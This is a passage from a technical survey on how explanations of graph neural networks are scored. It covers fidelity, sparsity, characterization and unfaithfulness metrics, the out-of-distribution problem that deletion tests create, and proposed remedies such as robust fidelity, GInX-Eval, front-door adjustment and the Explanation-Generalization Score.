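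The target can also be the true label, which can change the score when the network is wrong. Suppose a harmless molecule gets a probability of 0.90 for "toxic", and deleting S lowers it to 0.30. Fid+ is 0.60 for the predicted label but −0.60 for the true label, because the probability of "harmless" rises from 0.10 to 0.70. *GraphFramEx* treats using the predicted label as explaining the model and using the true label as explaining the phenomenon, and only explaining the model concerns faithfulness.

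Most of the formulas in *GraphFramEx* take the absolute value of each change, while those in the survey keep the sign. With signs, changes of +0.30 and −0.30 on two graphs average to zero. Signed Fid− also has no natural best value. On a dataset of tweets converted to graphs of words, Yuan and colleagues report a Fid− of −0.11 for SubgraphX, so the network was on average more confident about the explanation alone than about the whole tweet. Because lower counts as better, this score beats the zero of an explanation that reproduces the original probability exactly, although the exact one is arguably more faithful.

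Neither score is informative without the size of the explanation. An explainer that returned the entire graph would have a perfect Fid− of zero. Researchers therefore report sparsity as well:

Sparsity = average over graphs of [ 1 − (size of S / size of G) ]

An explanation's size can be measured in nodes, edges or features. Explainers compared at equal sparsity can still produce some explanations that are too large to read. A sparsity of 0.7 keeps 6 edges of a 20-edge graph but 180 of a 600-edge graph. *GraphFramEx* instead fixes the number of edges, using ten in its main experiments.

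Fidelity scores also need to be compared with a random baseline. In the survey's results for the artificial BA-2Motifs graphs at a sparsity of 0.7, GNNExplainer has a Fid+ of 0.50, about the same as the 0.49 for a random selection. Random deletion usually damages the motif, because a random 30% of the nodes in a 25-node graph will include at least one of the five motif nodes about five times in six. On BBBP, a set of real molecules, random selection scores only 0.12, so a Fid+ of 0.50 would be impressive there.

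### Combining the measurements into one score

*GraphFramEx* merges the two fidelity scores into a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

Characterization = (w₊ + w₋) / ( w₊ / Fid+ + w₋ / (1 − Fid−) )

The weights w₊ and w₋ add up to 1 and set the relative importance of necessity and sufficiency. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. With equal weights, a Fid+ of 0.1 and a perfect Fid− of 0 give a score of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. *GraphFramEx* deliberately uses a measure with this property because it treats explanations that are both necessary and sufficient as the most informative. The drawback is that redundant evidence scores very low. In the molecule with two toxic groups, an explanation that names one group has a characterization score of 0.02, even though the network does respond to that group.

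A different score, unfaithfulness, compares whole probability distributions. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, credit it to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* and write it as:

Unfaithfulness = 1 − exp( −KL( P_original ‖ P_explanation ) )

P_original is the network's class probabilities on the full graph, and P_explanation is its class probabilities on the explanation alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P_original × ln(P_original / P_explanation) over the classes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit, so the exponential maps it to a range from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

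Unfaithfulness measures roughly the same thing as Fid−, but it also penalises a rise in confidence. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.90 on the full graph and 0.99 on the explanation alone, the signed Fid− is −0.09, which counts as better than perfect. Unfaithfulness is 0.13, which is worse than the 0.01 for an explanation that gives 0.85.

### A worked example with an invented molecule

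In this invented example, a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being toxic, and two explainers mark different parts of the molecule, A and B.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the whole molecule | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability for the explanation alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Probability for the molecule without the explanation | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fid+ | 0.60 | 0.70 |
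| Fid− | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Characterization score, equal weights | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A's characterization score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 0.74. B scores higher only because removing B lowers the probability more than removing A does.

Suppose that removing A leaves a compound much like others in the training data, while removing B cuts the molecule into fragments unlike any training molecule. The network's output of 0.20 for those fragments could mean that B was important, or that the network tends to label unfamiliar fragments "non-toxic".

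Suppose a chemist replaces B with a harmless group of similar size, leaving an ordinary molecule, and the network gives it 0.55. On this evidence, losing B accounts for 0.35 of the original fall, and the strangeness of the fragments accounts for the other 0.35. A Fid+ of 0.35 would bring B's characterization score down to 0.51, well below A's. The original scores ranked B first because of how the molecule broke apart. Unfaithfulness would not have revealed the problem, since it doesn't measure what happens when the explanation is removed.

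### The out-of-distribution problem

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the network's training data. Training fits a network's outputs to the training graphs but does little to constrain its outputs for very different graphs. Deletion easily produces such graphs, since removing a few atoms can open a ring or split a molecule into pieces that can't exchange messages.

A standard classifier still gives an answer for such a graph. Its probabilities must add up to 1, and it has no output for "unfamiliar". The answer may depend on the number of nodes, the number of links per node, or some other property that the deletion happened to change. The fidelity formulas then attribute the entire change in the output to the deleted part:

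measured change = effect of the lost information + effect of the unfamiliar graph

The researcher observes only the sum of the two effects, and the second can also be negative. If a network tends to label fragments "toxic", deleting an important group might hardly change the output, so Fid+ would be too low.

Fid− has the same problem, and it is often worse. An NO₂ group has three atoms, while the molecules in one common dataset have about 30, so a network given only the group has to classify a graph a tenth of the usual size. A poor Fid− may therefore mean that the group was irrelevant, or just that the network has never classified a graph that small.

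Testing more graphs does not necessarily help. If an explainer tends to mark atoms in the middle of molecules, removing those atoms will tend to break the molecules apart, and the explainer's average Fid+ may stay too high. An explainer that searches for the subgraph with the largest effect on the output may even favour deletions that produce strange graphs.

### Evidence that the problem occurs in practice

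*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) provides evidence that real networks behave this way. It criticises a kind of score that Amara and Ying had recently recommended in *GraphFramEx*.

Amara and colleagues first looked at a network's internal representations of molecules. They used the 2,951-compound MUTAG dataset, which is larger than the 188-molecule dataset of the same name. They computed embeddings (the vectors from which the GNN predicts each graph's label) for whole molecules and for explanations, then plotted them in two dimensions using the projection methods t-SNE and UMAP. In both plots, explanations of a toxic molecule lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones. The network also classified these explanations as non-toxic, although Amara and colleagues regard them as valid toxic fragments.

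This fits the out-of-distribution account but does not establish it. Two-dimensional projections can distort distances, and the paper does not report distances between the original vectors. The position of the fragments is also ambiguous, because an explanation that left out what the network used would land among the non-toxic molecules too, as it should. Ruling this out would require separate evidence that the network had used those fragments.

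A deletion experiment on artificial graphs is more convincing. In BA-HouseGrid, every graph has a random base of 80 nodes with several houses or several grids attached, and the type of motif determines the label. Amara and colleagues deliberately deleted edges in the wrong order, starting with those outside the motifs. The motifs contain only about 6.5% of the edges, so deleting 90% of a typical graph's edges can leave them intact. The network's accuracy still fell, although it should have stayed constant if the network relied only on the motifs. The same happened on MUTAG.

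Accuracy did not fall when Amara and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs, although fine-tuning has its own complications. The remaining edges therefore still contained enough information to separate the classes. The original network failed to use that information, probably because the reduced graphs were unfamiliar, but it might also have relied partly on the deleted edges. Some networks trained on BA-2Motifs seem to have learned to use the average number of edges per node. Such a network would lose accuracy as the base graph was deleted, and that loss would be a correct result of the deletion test.

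### Two ways to delete an edge

Amara and colleagues also compared two ways of deleting part of a graph. Hard removal takes out edges, along with any nodes left without a link. Soft removal keeps all the nodes and edges but sets the weights of the unwanted edges to zero. Both are supposed to remove the same information, so they should produce similar rankings of explainers.

Amara and colleagues ranked explainers by faithfulness, which they define as 1 minus the average absolute change in probability when the network receives only the explanation. The top three explainers under hard removal differed from the top three under soft removal on five of the six datasets. The exception was Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring.

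How some networks use edge weights helps explain the difference. In one of the architectures tested, a layer applies a learned function to the edge weight, adds the result to the neighbour's vector, and passes on the sum, with any negative values set to zero. Suppose the neighbour's number is 5 and the learned function doubles the weight. An edge with weight 1 then carries the message 7. Soft removal sets the weight to zero, which changes the message to 5 and leaves the neighbour's information in place. Only hard removal stops the message. Amara and colleagues conclude that the network does not fully ignore softly removed edges.

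Hard removal stops the message, but it can leave an explanation in several disconnected pieces. An explainer that marks important edges in different parts of a graph may score badly because the network cannot pass messages between those parts. The disagreement in rankings is good evidence that fidelity depends on how the researcher deletes edges. It is weaker evidence about the effect of unfamiliar graphs, because the two deletion methods also remove different amounts of information.

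### The same names for opposite measurements

Even a careful deletion test is hard to compare with others if researchers define Fid+ differently. Two recent papers give formulas for it that conflict with the survey's.

*QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) presents an explainer that computes Shapley values with a simulated quantum computer. The paper defines Fid+ as the probability for the explanation alone minus the probability for the full graph, which is the survey's Fid− with its sign reversed. Its Fid− is the probability for the full graph minus the probability after the explanation is removed, which is the survey's Fid+.

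Like the survey, Zhang and colleagues introduce Fid+ as a test of removing important nodes. However, their formula for Fid+ gives the share of graphs whose label changes when only the explanation is kept, and their formula for Fid− gives the share whose label changes when the explanation is removed. *GraphFramEx* defines the two the other way around.

Applying each set of printed formulas to explanation A from the invented molecule gives these results:

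| Source | Fid+ tests | Fid− tests | Fid+ for A | Fid− for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, probability version | removing A | keeping only A | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| *GraphFramEx*, accuracy version | removing A | keeping only A | 1 | 0 |
| Jena and colleagues | keeping only A | removing A | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | keeping only A | removing A | 0 | 1 |

The values in the first two rows, 0.60 and 1, differ only because one uses probabilities and the other uses labels. The lower two rows change the tests themselves.

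The text of *QGShap* also contradicts its formula. Jena and colleagues write that a good explainer should have a low Fid−, because removing the important nodes should change the prediction substantially. Under their formula, however, a large fall in probability produces a high Fid−. Explanation A would score 0.60, while an explanation whose removal changed nothing would score zero, which the text implies is ideal.

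The Fid+ of 1.00 that Jena and colleagues report cannot come from their printed formula either. With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5 on the full graph and at most 1 on the explanation alone, so subtracting the first from the second gives at most 0.5. They may have reported the probability for the explanation alone, without the subtraction, which would match their description of Fid+ as the network's confidence when it receives only the top-ranked nodes.

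The reversal in Zhang and colleagues' appendix also affects the characterization score, because they put their Fid+ and Fid− into the formula from *GraphFramEx* without adjusting it. Suppose an explainer's explanations preserve the label on 90% of graphs when kept alone and change it on 80% when removed. Under the definitions in *GraphFramEx*, Fid+ is 0.8 and Fid− is 0.1, so the score is 0.85. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, Fid+ is 0.1 and Fid− is 0.8, so the score falls to 0.13. A useless explainer, whose explanations never preserve the label when kept and never change it when removed, would score a perfect 1. The reversal does not affect their main results, which use a different measure.

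*GInX-Eval* has a smaller error in its appendix, which prints the formula for keeping the explanation under the heading "Remove" and the formula for removing it under "Keep". The accompanying text describes both scores correctly.

Definitions of sparsity also vary. Jena and colleagues count a node as part of the explanation if its importance is at least a tenth of the highest importance in the graph. Suppose an explainer gives two of eight nodes an importance of 1, four nodes 0.2 and two nodes zero, and the researcher deletes the top two. The survey's formula gives a sparsity of 0.75 because the explanation contains only the two deleted nodes. Jena and colleagues' formula gives 0.25 because the four nodes at 0.2 are also included.

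Copying a Fid+ score from one paper into another paper's table can therefore reverse a comparison. Before using the score, a researcher has to check whether the test kept or removed the explanation, whether the score used labels or probabilities, and how the deletion was done.

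## Can the deletion test be repaired?

Agreed definitions would make fidelity scores comparable, but the scores would still depend on how a network responds to graphs unlike its training data. Researchers have proposed several remedies, each of which adds its own assumption. They have tried deleting less of the graph, training the network further on damaged graphs, and filling the gaps with generated edges. A 2026 proposal replaces deletion with a test of whether an explanation helps a new network to generalise.

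### Deleting only a few edges

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) define a good explanation as a small subgraph that accounts for nearly all the information the input carries about the prediction. Nobody can compute this information directly because there are far too many possible graphs, so a practical score should at least rank explanations in the same order as the definition would.

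They construct a case where ordinary fidelity fails to do so. A classifier outputs "yes" if a graph contains a ring through all its nodes and has at least a minimum number of edges, which nearly every graph in the dataset does. The ring is the correct explanation, but it has too few edges on its own, so the classifier outputs "no" when given only the ring. Deleting the ring lowers the output as much as keeping only the ring does, so Fid+ minus Fid− is zero. A random half of the edges would also score zero, because neither that half nor the rest contains the whole ring.

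Their remedy, robust fidelity, deletes a small random part of the graph and averages over many draws:

Robust Fid+ = average of [ f(G) − f(G without a random share α₁ of S) ]

Robust Fid− = average of [ f(G) − f(S plus a random share α₂ of the complement) ]

S is the explanation subgraph and f(G) is the probability of the original prediction. The combined score is robust Fid+ minus robust Fid−, and higher is better. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 deletes nothing, so every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, with 50 draws per graph. For a house graph with 26 edges, ordinary Fid+ deletes all six edges of the house and ordinary Fid− deletes the other 20. With Zheng and colleagues' settings, robust Fid+ deletes an average of 0.6 of the house edges and robust Fid− deletes an average of 2 of the others.

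To test whether lightly thinned graphs stay close to the training data, a small network was trained to compress each BA-2Motifs graph into two numbers. Plotted this way, the thinned graphs fell among the originals, while whole explanations and the graphs left after deleting them fell outside. The test covers only which nodes are linked, so a molecule with one missing bond could pass it and still be chemically impossible.

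The paper's case study on BA-2Motifs compares the planted motif with a wrong explanation that contains no information about the label:

| Score | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (higher is better) | −0.012 | −0.010 |
| Fid− (lower is better) | −0.036 | −0.052 |
| Fid+ minus Fid− | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Robust Fid+ | 0.169 | 0.009 |
| Robust Fid− | 0.002 | 0.103 |
| Robust combined score | 0.167 | −0.095 |

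Ordinary Fid− ranks the wrong explanation first, and the robust scores reverse the order. But the sign convention causes part of this failure. If Fid− used absolute changes, as most of the formulas in *GraphFramEx* do, the correct explanation would rank first by 0.036 to 0.052.

Deleting the whole motif barely changes the output, yet deleting about a tenth of it lowers the probability by 0.17. The network's output may be arbitrary when the whole motif is missing. The network may also assign this class by default, in which case it would be legitimate for the prediction to stay the same without the motif.

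In BA-2Motifs, deleting just the edge shared by a house's square and roof leaves a five-node ring, the motif of the other class. Some of the drop on house graphs may therefore come from new evidence for "ring" rather than lost evidence for "house".

The sign convention makes no difference in the second case study, on a molecule from MUTAG. The ordinary combined score is −0.008 for the reference explanation and 0.727 for a wrong one. The robust scores are −0.211 and −0.296, which is the right order but a small margin. Even with the reference explanation intact, deleting about a tenth of the other edges lowers the probability by 0.30. Either the network also uses other parts of the molecule, or a 10% deletion is enough to make its output unreliable.

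In their main validation test, Zheng and colleagues spoiled the reference explanations by removing between 0% and 90% of their edges and adding various amounts of irrelevant ones. They then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between each score and the number of edges removed or added. Fid+ should fall as that number grows, so its ideal correlation is −1. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are artificial datasets that attach rings or three-by-three grids to a tree.

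| Network | Dataset | Ordinary Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution network | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| Graph convolution network | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 |
| Graph convolution network | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| Graph convolution network | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |
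| Graph isomorphism network | BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The improvement is large in most rows, but the test is easier than it looks. Each correlation is based on the order of six averages, one for each level of damage, so a perfect result doesn't mean the score can rank two explanations of a single graph. The researchers also held the share of added edges fixed within each correlation, so the results don't show whether robust fidelity detects irrelevant edges.

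The choice of α₁ matters a great deal. On Tree-Cycles with the graph convolution network, the correlation becomes positive once α₁ exceeds about 0.2, so the score rewards worse explanations. A researcher without reference explanations could not detect this. The compressed representations would give some warning by showing how far the thinned graphs have moved from the originals, but they do not show how much movement a given network can tolerate.

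Small deletions also fail to reveal redundant evidence. In the earlier example, the network needs only four of a house's six edges, so at least three must be deleted to affect its prediction. With α₁ at 0.1, fewer than 2% of draws delete that many, so robust Fid+ would be close to zero for the correct explanation. Deleting the whole house would reveal the dependence but would also produce an unfamiliar graph. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that robust fidelity still favours large explanations.

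### Training the network on damaged graphs

Another approach is to make the damaged graphs familiar. Amara and colleagues designed GInX-Eval to do this, after showing that a network's accuracy can fall even when they delete only irrelevant edges. An explainer first ranks the edges of every graph. The researcher deletes the top 10% from all training and test graphs, trains the existing network further on the reduced training graphs (fine-tuning), and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The researcher then does the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. At each share t:

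GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deleting the top share t of the edges

A high value means that the network could not recover the label from what remained. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

EdgeRank = sum over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8 of (1 − t) × [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ]

If removing the first 10% of edges raises the error rate by 0.5, that adds 0.5 to EdgeRank. The same increase adds only 0.1 if it comes when between 80% and 90% of edges have been removed.

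The validation used BA-HouseGrid and three artificial explainers, which ranked the motif edges first, ranked them last, or ranked all edges at random. After fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply once 10% of the edges had been removed in the motif-first order, and it began to fall after 20% in the random order. Removing edges in the motif-last order did not lower accuracy, which matches the wrong-order deletions described earlier.

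Amara and colleagues then tested twelve real explainers and concluded that many were no better than random. Random deletion removed more informative edges than Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer or PGExplainer did, while GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did about as well as random deletion. The ordinary faithfulness score had ranked the gradient methods and occlusion above GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, so fine-tuning reversed the comparison. The paper is inconsistent about RCExplainer and PGExplainer, which a later passage lists among the methods that do well on GInX.

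Scoring no better than random deletion is also weak evidence against an explainer. On every dataset with reference explanations except Benzene, random deletion lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the reference explanation, so the score barely separates a supposedly correct explanation from a random one. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few of them at random causes most of the drop in accuracy. If so, GInX-Eval may be unable to tell a complete explanation from part of one.

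Redundancy also limits how high a good explanation can score. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned network was still about 85% accurate with a random half of the edges deleted. Deleting 90% of the edges, starting with those in the reference explanation, lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The remaining fragments evidently carried a lot of information about the label, so even a perfect explanation could not have scored very high.

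The more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the network that the explanation describes. Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset contains two groups, and the original network relies only on the first. An explainer correctly marks the first group. After that group is deleted, the network learns during fine-tuning to use the second, so accuracy stays high and GInX-Eval rates the first group as uninformative. The test has measured whether the rest of the molecule contains a substitute for the first group rather than whether the original network relied on it.

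The deletions can also reveal the label. An explainer might mark central bonds in toxic molecules and outer bonds in harmless ones. Deleting the marked bonds would then break the toxic molecules into pieces and leave the harmless ones mostly whole, and a network trained on the results could learn to predict toxicity from the breakage. Accuracy would again stay high, whether or not the original network relied on the marked bonds.

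In reply to concerns about retraining, Amara and colleagues argue that it is necessary because without it nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the graphs were unfamiliar to the network. They present GInX-Eval as a tool for validating other metrics and reference explanations, and advise against routine use because it takes so much computation. (Testing twelve explainers at nine levels of deletion requires 108 rounds of fine-tuning for each network and dataset.) This is a fair defence of fine-tuning as a way to study the information in a dataset, but it doesn't answer the objection that the fine-tuned network is not the one being explained. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the new network may resemble the old one, but the two may still use different edges.

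Researchers also disagree about whether retraining is practical. Zheng and colleagues reject it because evaluators often have only black-box access to a network and cannot retrain it. Amara and colleagues claim that their procedure suits networks available only through an online interface, but this would require the provider to offer fine-tuning. F-Fidelity, a 2025 successor to robust fidelity, also fine-tunes the network, so it also needs evidence that the tuned network still represents the original.

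### Filling in the missing part

The third remedy repairs the graph and leaves the network unchanged. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with a graph that a network classified as "house". The network gave the planted house on its own a probability of only 0.21, but gave 0.70 to a different subgraph with less of the relevant information.

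They treat the distribution shift as a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the subgraph under test and the network's output and so creates a misleading association between them. Since nobody can measure the shift directly, they borrow a technique from causal inference called front-door adjustment, which traces an effect through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is a surrogate, G*, which is a plausible full graph built around the explanation subgraph S:

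effect of S = sum over G* of P(G* given S) × [ sum over S′ of P(label given G* and S′) × P(S′) ]

The first factor is the probability of each surrogate given S. The bracket averages the network's output for that surrogate over the subgraphs S′ that could have produced it. Because a network that receives only G* gives the same output whichever S′ produced G*, the bracket should reduce to the network's output on G*. The researcher therefore completes the explanation in many plausible ways, runs the unchanged network on each completed graph, and averages the results.

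Wu and colleagues generate the completions with a model trained to reconstruct missing edges, alongside a second network trained to distinguish its graphs from real ones. In one example, the explanation of a negative film review marks words such as "weak" and "n't funny". The classifier gives this subgraph a probability of 0.385 on its own, and the adjusted score over 50 generated completions is 0.913.

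The method assumes that the surrogates resemble real graphs and add no evidence of their own, but neither assumption is safe. As the paper concedes, the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation subgraph. Given the three atoms of an NO₂ group, it can rearrange them but cannot build a molecule around them. The surrogate therefore has no more atoms than the explanation, whose small size was one of the main reasons for distrusting Fid−.

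The second assumption may fail because the generator learns what each class looks like during training. One term in its objective pulls together the representations of graphs with the same label, and the network that scores realism also receives the label. A generator that recognises the class from a subgraph could add typical features of that class, and the network being explained would then respond to those additions. The encoder also receives the full graph as well as the subgraph, so evidence from the complement can reach the surrogate that way too.

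Wu and colleagues compared rankings of six explainers with reference rankings on three datasets. For two of the datasets, the reference ranking was based on each explainer's accuracy against reference explanations. These were TR3, in which each graph is a random tree with one of three motifs attached, and a set of graphs made from handwritten digits. For the third, a dataset of film reviews, the reference ranking came from a user study.

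| Dataset | Rank correlation, subgraph alone | Rank correlation, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means that only two adjacent explainers have swapped places in the ranking. The recovery is impressive on TR3, where the network assigned many of the bare subgraphs to the same class and several explainers were practically tied. The ranking improved only slightly on film reviews.

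The digit ranking is nearly right, but the six adjusted averages behind it run from 10.8% to 12.3%, close to the 10% that guessing uniformly among ten digits would give. The network hardly recognises the digits in the completed graphs, and some explainers ranked next to each other differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Scores for individual explanations also track the references poorly. For GNNExplainer on the digits, the correlation rises from −0.11 to 0.17, and Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to the generator.

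In their own measurements, completing the motifs recovers only part of the lost probability. On TR3, the network gives full graphs an average probability of 0.958 and planted motifs alone 0.438. Completing the motifs raises this to 0.603, which recovers about a third of the loss. For the digits, it recovers about a quarter.

Fang and colleagues proposed another score, OAR, in 2023. Zheng and colleagues describe it as judging explanations by adversarial robustness, which is how well a prediction withstands small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. This makes sense because a network that relies only on the explanation subgraph should keep its prediction when the rest of the graph changes. But the prediction might also stay the same because the changes were too small, and a search for harmful changes can produce the unfamiliar graphs that the researcher wanted to avoid. Zheng and colleagues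 also object to adversarial tests in general, because the results depend on random starting values.

### Testing whether an explanation helps a new network

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, deliberately uses unfamiliar graphs. They assume that the true causes of a label stay the same when other properties of the data change. A network that relies mainly on those causes should therefore perform better on, for example, molecules heavier than any it saw in training.

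The procedure begins with an ordinary network trained on one part of the data. An explainer marks the top 30% of nodes in each graph, and the researchers look for the connected pattern that occurs most often among the marked nodes. They mark every occurrence of that pattern in the graphs of the positive class and train a new network with a penalty on its sensitivity to all the unmarked nodes. Finally, they compare the two networks on graphs from a different part of the data:

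EGS = 100% × (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without

If the ordinary network has a balanced accuracy of 80% on the shifted graphs and the guided network has 84%, the explainer's EGS is 5%. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight.

The study uses two artificial datasets, with triangles and pentagons as motifs, and two sets of molecules. One is a version of MUTAG with 4,592 molecules, and the other concerns fluoride and carbonyl groups. Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts according to a property such as molecular weight or the number of motifs. They trained 11,200 networks, using four network architectures, eight explainers, an unguided baseline, guidance from reference explanations and five rounds of cross-validation.

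For the graph attention network, all 32 reported scores for guidance from reference explanations are positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. Reference explanations also beat all eight explainers in the comparisons on triangles and on MUTAG by molecular weight. But other architectures gained less, and the graph isomorphism network got worse on two parts of the fluoride and carbonyl data.

For each part of the data, the paper takes the highest of the values from the three other parts as the final EGS, which makes positive scores more likely. If guidance had no effect and the three values were independent noise around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times in eight. The true chance depends on how correlated the three values are. Reporting the average would have been more convincing.

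Many explainers score exactly zero on the triangle data because of the procedure itself. The most common pattern among the nodes they mark is often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in a graph. Marking every occurrence of that path then marks every node, so the penalty has no effect and the guided network is the same as the ordinary one. An explainer could therefore score zero even if it had found most of the triangles.

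EGS therefore measures the explanation only indirectly. It reduces all of an explainer's output to one recurring pattern, and the result depends on whether a new network can use that pattern. More importantly, explanations score well for identifying the causes of the label, even if the original network used something else. Suppose a network predicts toxicity from a harmless group that happened to accompany the toxic one in its training data. A faithful explanation marks the harmless group. Guiding a new network towards that group makes it generalise badly, so the explainer gets a low EGS even though its explanation is accurate. Zhang and colleagues say that their target is the true cause, so this limits what EGS can replace. It can help a chemist looking for the structures behind a property, but not an auditor who needs to know what a deployed network relies on.

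### Validation with reference explanations

Researchers need these scores most on data that lacks reference explanations, but all four approaches with detailed results below were validated using reference explanations.

| Remedy | Assumption it adds | References used to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fidelity (Zheng and colleagues) | Small random deletions reveal what the network uses | Planted motifs; NH₂ and NO₂ groups in MUTAG |
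| GInX-Eval (Amara and colleagues) | The fine-tuned network needs the same edges as the original | Planted houses and grids |
| Adjusted score (Wu and colleagues) | The generator completes a graph without adding evidence | Planted motifs; digit shapes; users' choices |
| EGS (Zhang and colleagues) | Guidance towards the causes of a label improves generalisation | Planted motifs; annotations by chemists |

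GInX-Eval also depends on reference explanations because Amara and colleagues use the size of these explanations to choose what share of edges to delete in each dataset. They compare all explainers at that share, since explainers mark different numbers of edges. For BBBP, which has no reference explanations, they chose 30%.

The importance of this dependence varies with what a score is supposed to measure. GInX-Eval and EGS are mainly supposed to measure information about the true label, so a planted motif is a fair test for them because it determines the label by construction. For molecules, Zhang and colleagues also removed every example whose label disagreed with the annotations. This makes the annotations accurate for the remaining data, but it also makes that data cleaner than most chemical data.

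Robust fidelity and the adjusted score are meant to describe a particular network, so a motif is the right answer only if that network used it. Wu and colleagues admit that their references may not match the network's decision process exactly. Zheng and colleagues infer from high accuracy that their networks used the motifs, but the average-degree rule in BA-2Motifs shows why high accuracy doesn't prove this. On MUTAG, their networks reached only 81% and 82% test accuracy.

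Robust fidelity failed completely in one case, the graph isomorphism network on Tree-Grid, where robust Fid+ rose steadily as the explanations got worse (a correlation of 1.000). Zheng and colleagues suggest that this architecture generalises poorly to node classification, but their accuracy table shows that it reached 97% on the test set, against 94% for the graph convolution network, on which robust fidelity worked perfectly. Small deletions may still mislead the graph isomorphism network, which would make the metric unreliable. Or the network may classify nodes without using the whole grid, in which case the reference explanation is wrong and its low score was correct. The correlation is equally consistent with both possibilities, and choosing between them would require independent evidence of what the network used.

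## Do different metrics agree, and does a perfect score mean a useful explanation?

A researcher without independent evidence of what a network used could compute several scores and trust the explanations that do well on all of them. This only works if the scores measure the same property. It also assumes that an explanation with a perfect score is useful, although for some networks the only explanation that can get a perfect score is the whole input graph.

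### A common template for sufficiency and necessity

Most faithfulness scores for GNNs are versions of two formulas, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025). To use either formula, a researcher has to choose a divergence and a distribution of permitted changes. The divergence measures how far the network's output moves when a changed graph G′ replaces the original graph G. The distribution determines how G′ may differ from G. Then:

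Sufficiency average = average of divergence(output on G, output on G′), where G′ changes only the complement

Necessity average = average of divergence(output on G, output on G′), where G′ changes only the explanation subgraph

A good explanation has a small sufficiency average, because the rest of the graph should not matter, and a large necessity average, because the marked part should. The existing scores fit the template as follows:

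| Score | What it estimates | Divergence | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Sufficiency | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Set the complement's features to zero |
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Change in the predicted label's probability | Zero the complement's features and delete its edges |
| Robust Fid− | Sufficiency | Same as Fid− | Delete a random part of the complement's edges |
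| Probability of sufficiency | Sufficiency | Whether the prediction stays the same | Multiply the complement by the importance scores |
| Fid+ | Necessity | Change in the predicted label's probability | Zero the explanation's features and delete its edges |
| Robust Fid+ | Necessity | Same as Fid+ | Delete a random part of the explanation's edges |
| Probability of necessity | Necessity | Whether the prediction changes | Multiply the explanation by the importance scores |

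Azzolin and colleagues convert the averages to exp(−sufficiency average) and 1 − exp(−necessity average), so that higher values are better for both. Their faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two. They describe the converted scores as running from 0 to 1, but the real range depends on the divergence. If the divergence is the change in one probability, it can't exceed 1, so necessity can't exceed 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63, and faithfulness can't exceed 0.77. Their experiments use the L1 divergence, which adds up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities and can reach 2, raising the limit for necessity to 0.86. They also warn that a value such as 0.5 means different things under different metrics.

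### Changing the test can change the ranking

Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being toxic. If a researcher keeps the explanation and deletes the rest of the molecule, the probability falls to 0.85. That change of 0.05 gives a sufficiency score of 0.95. If the researcher instead replaces the rest with parts of other molecules, the probability falls to 0.40 each time. That change of 0.50 gives a score of 0.61. The same explanation of the same prediction gets a different sufficiency score depending on whether the rest of the molecule is deleted or replaced.

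Azzolin and colleagues prove that the gap between two tests' scores can be as wide as the divergence allows. An explanation can be perfectly sufficient under one set of permitted changes and still get the worst possible score on a second test. This happens if another graph contains the explanation but gets a completely different output, and the second test uses only that graph. The proof doesn't show how often tests disagree this much. The argument applies to tests that researchers use, because it only requires that the tests try different graphs, as unfaithfulness, Fid− and robust Fid− do.

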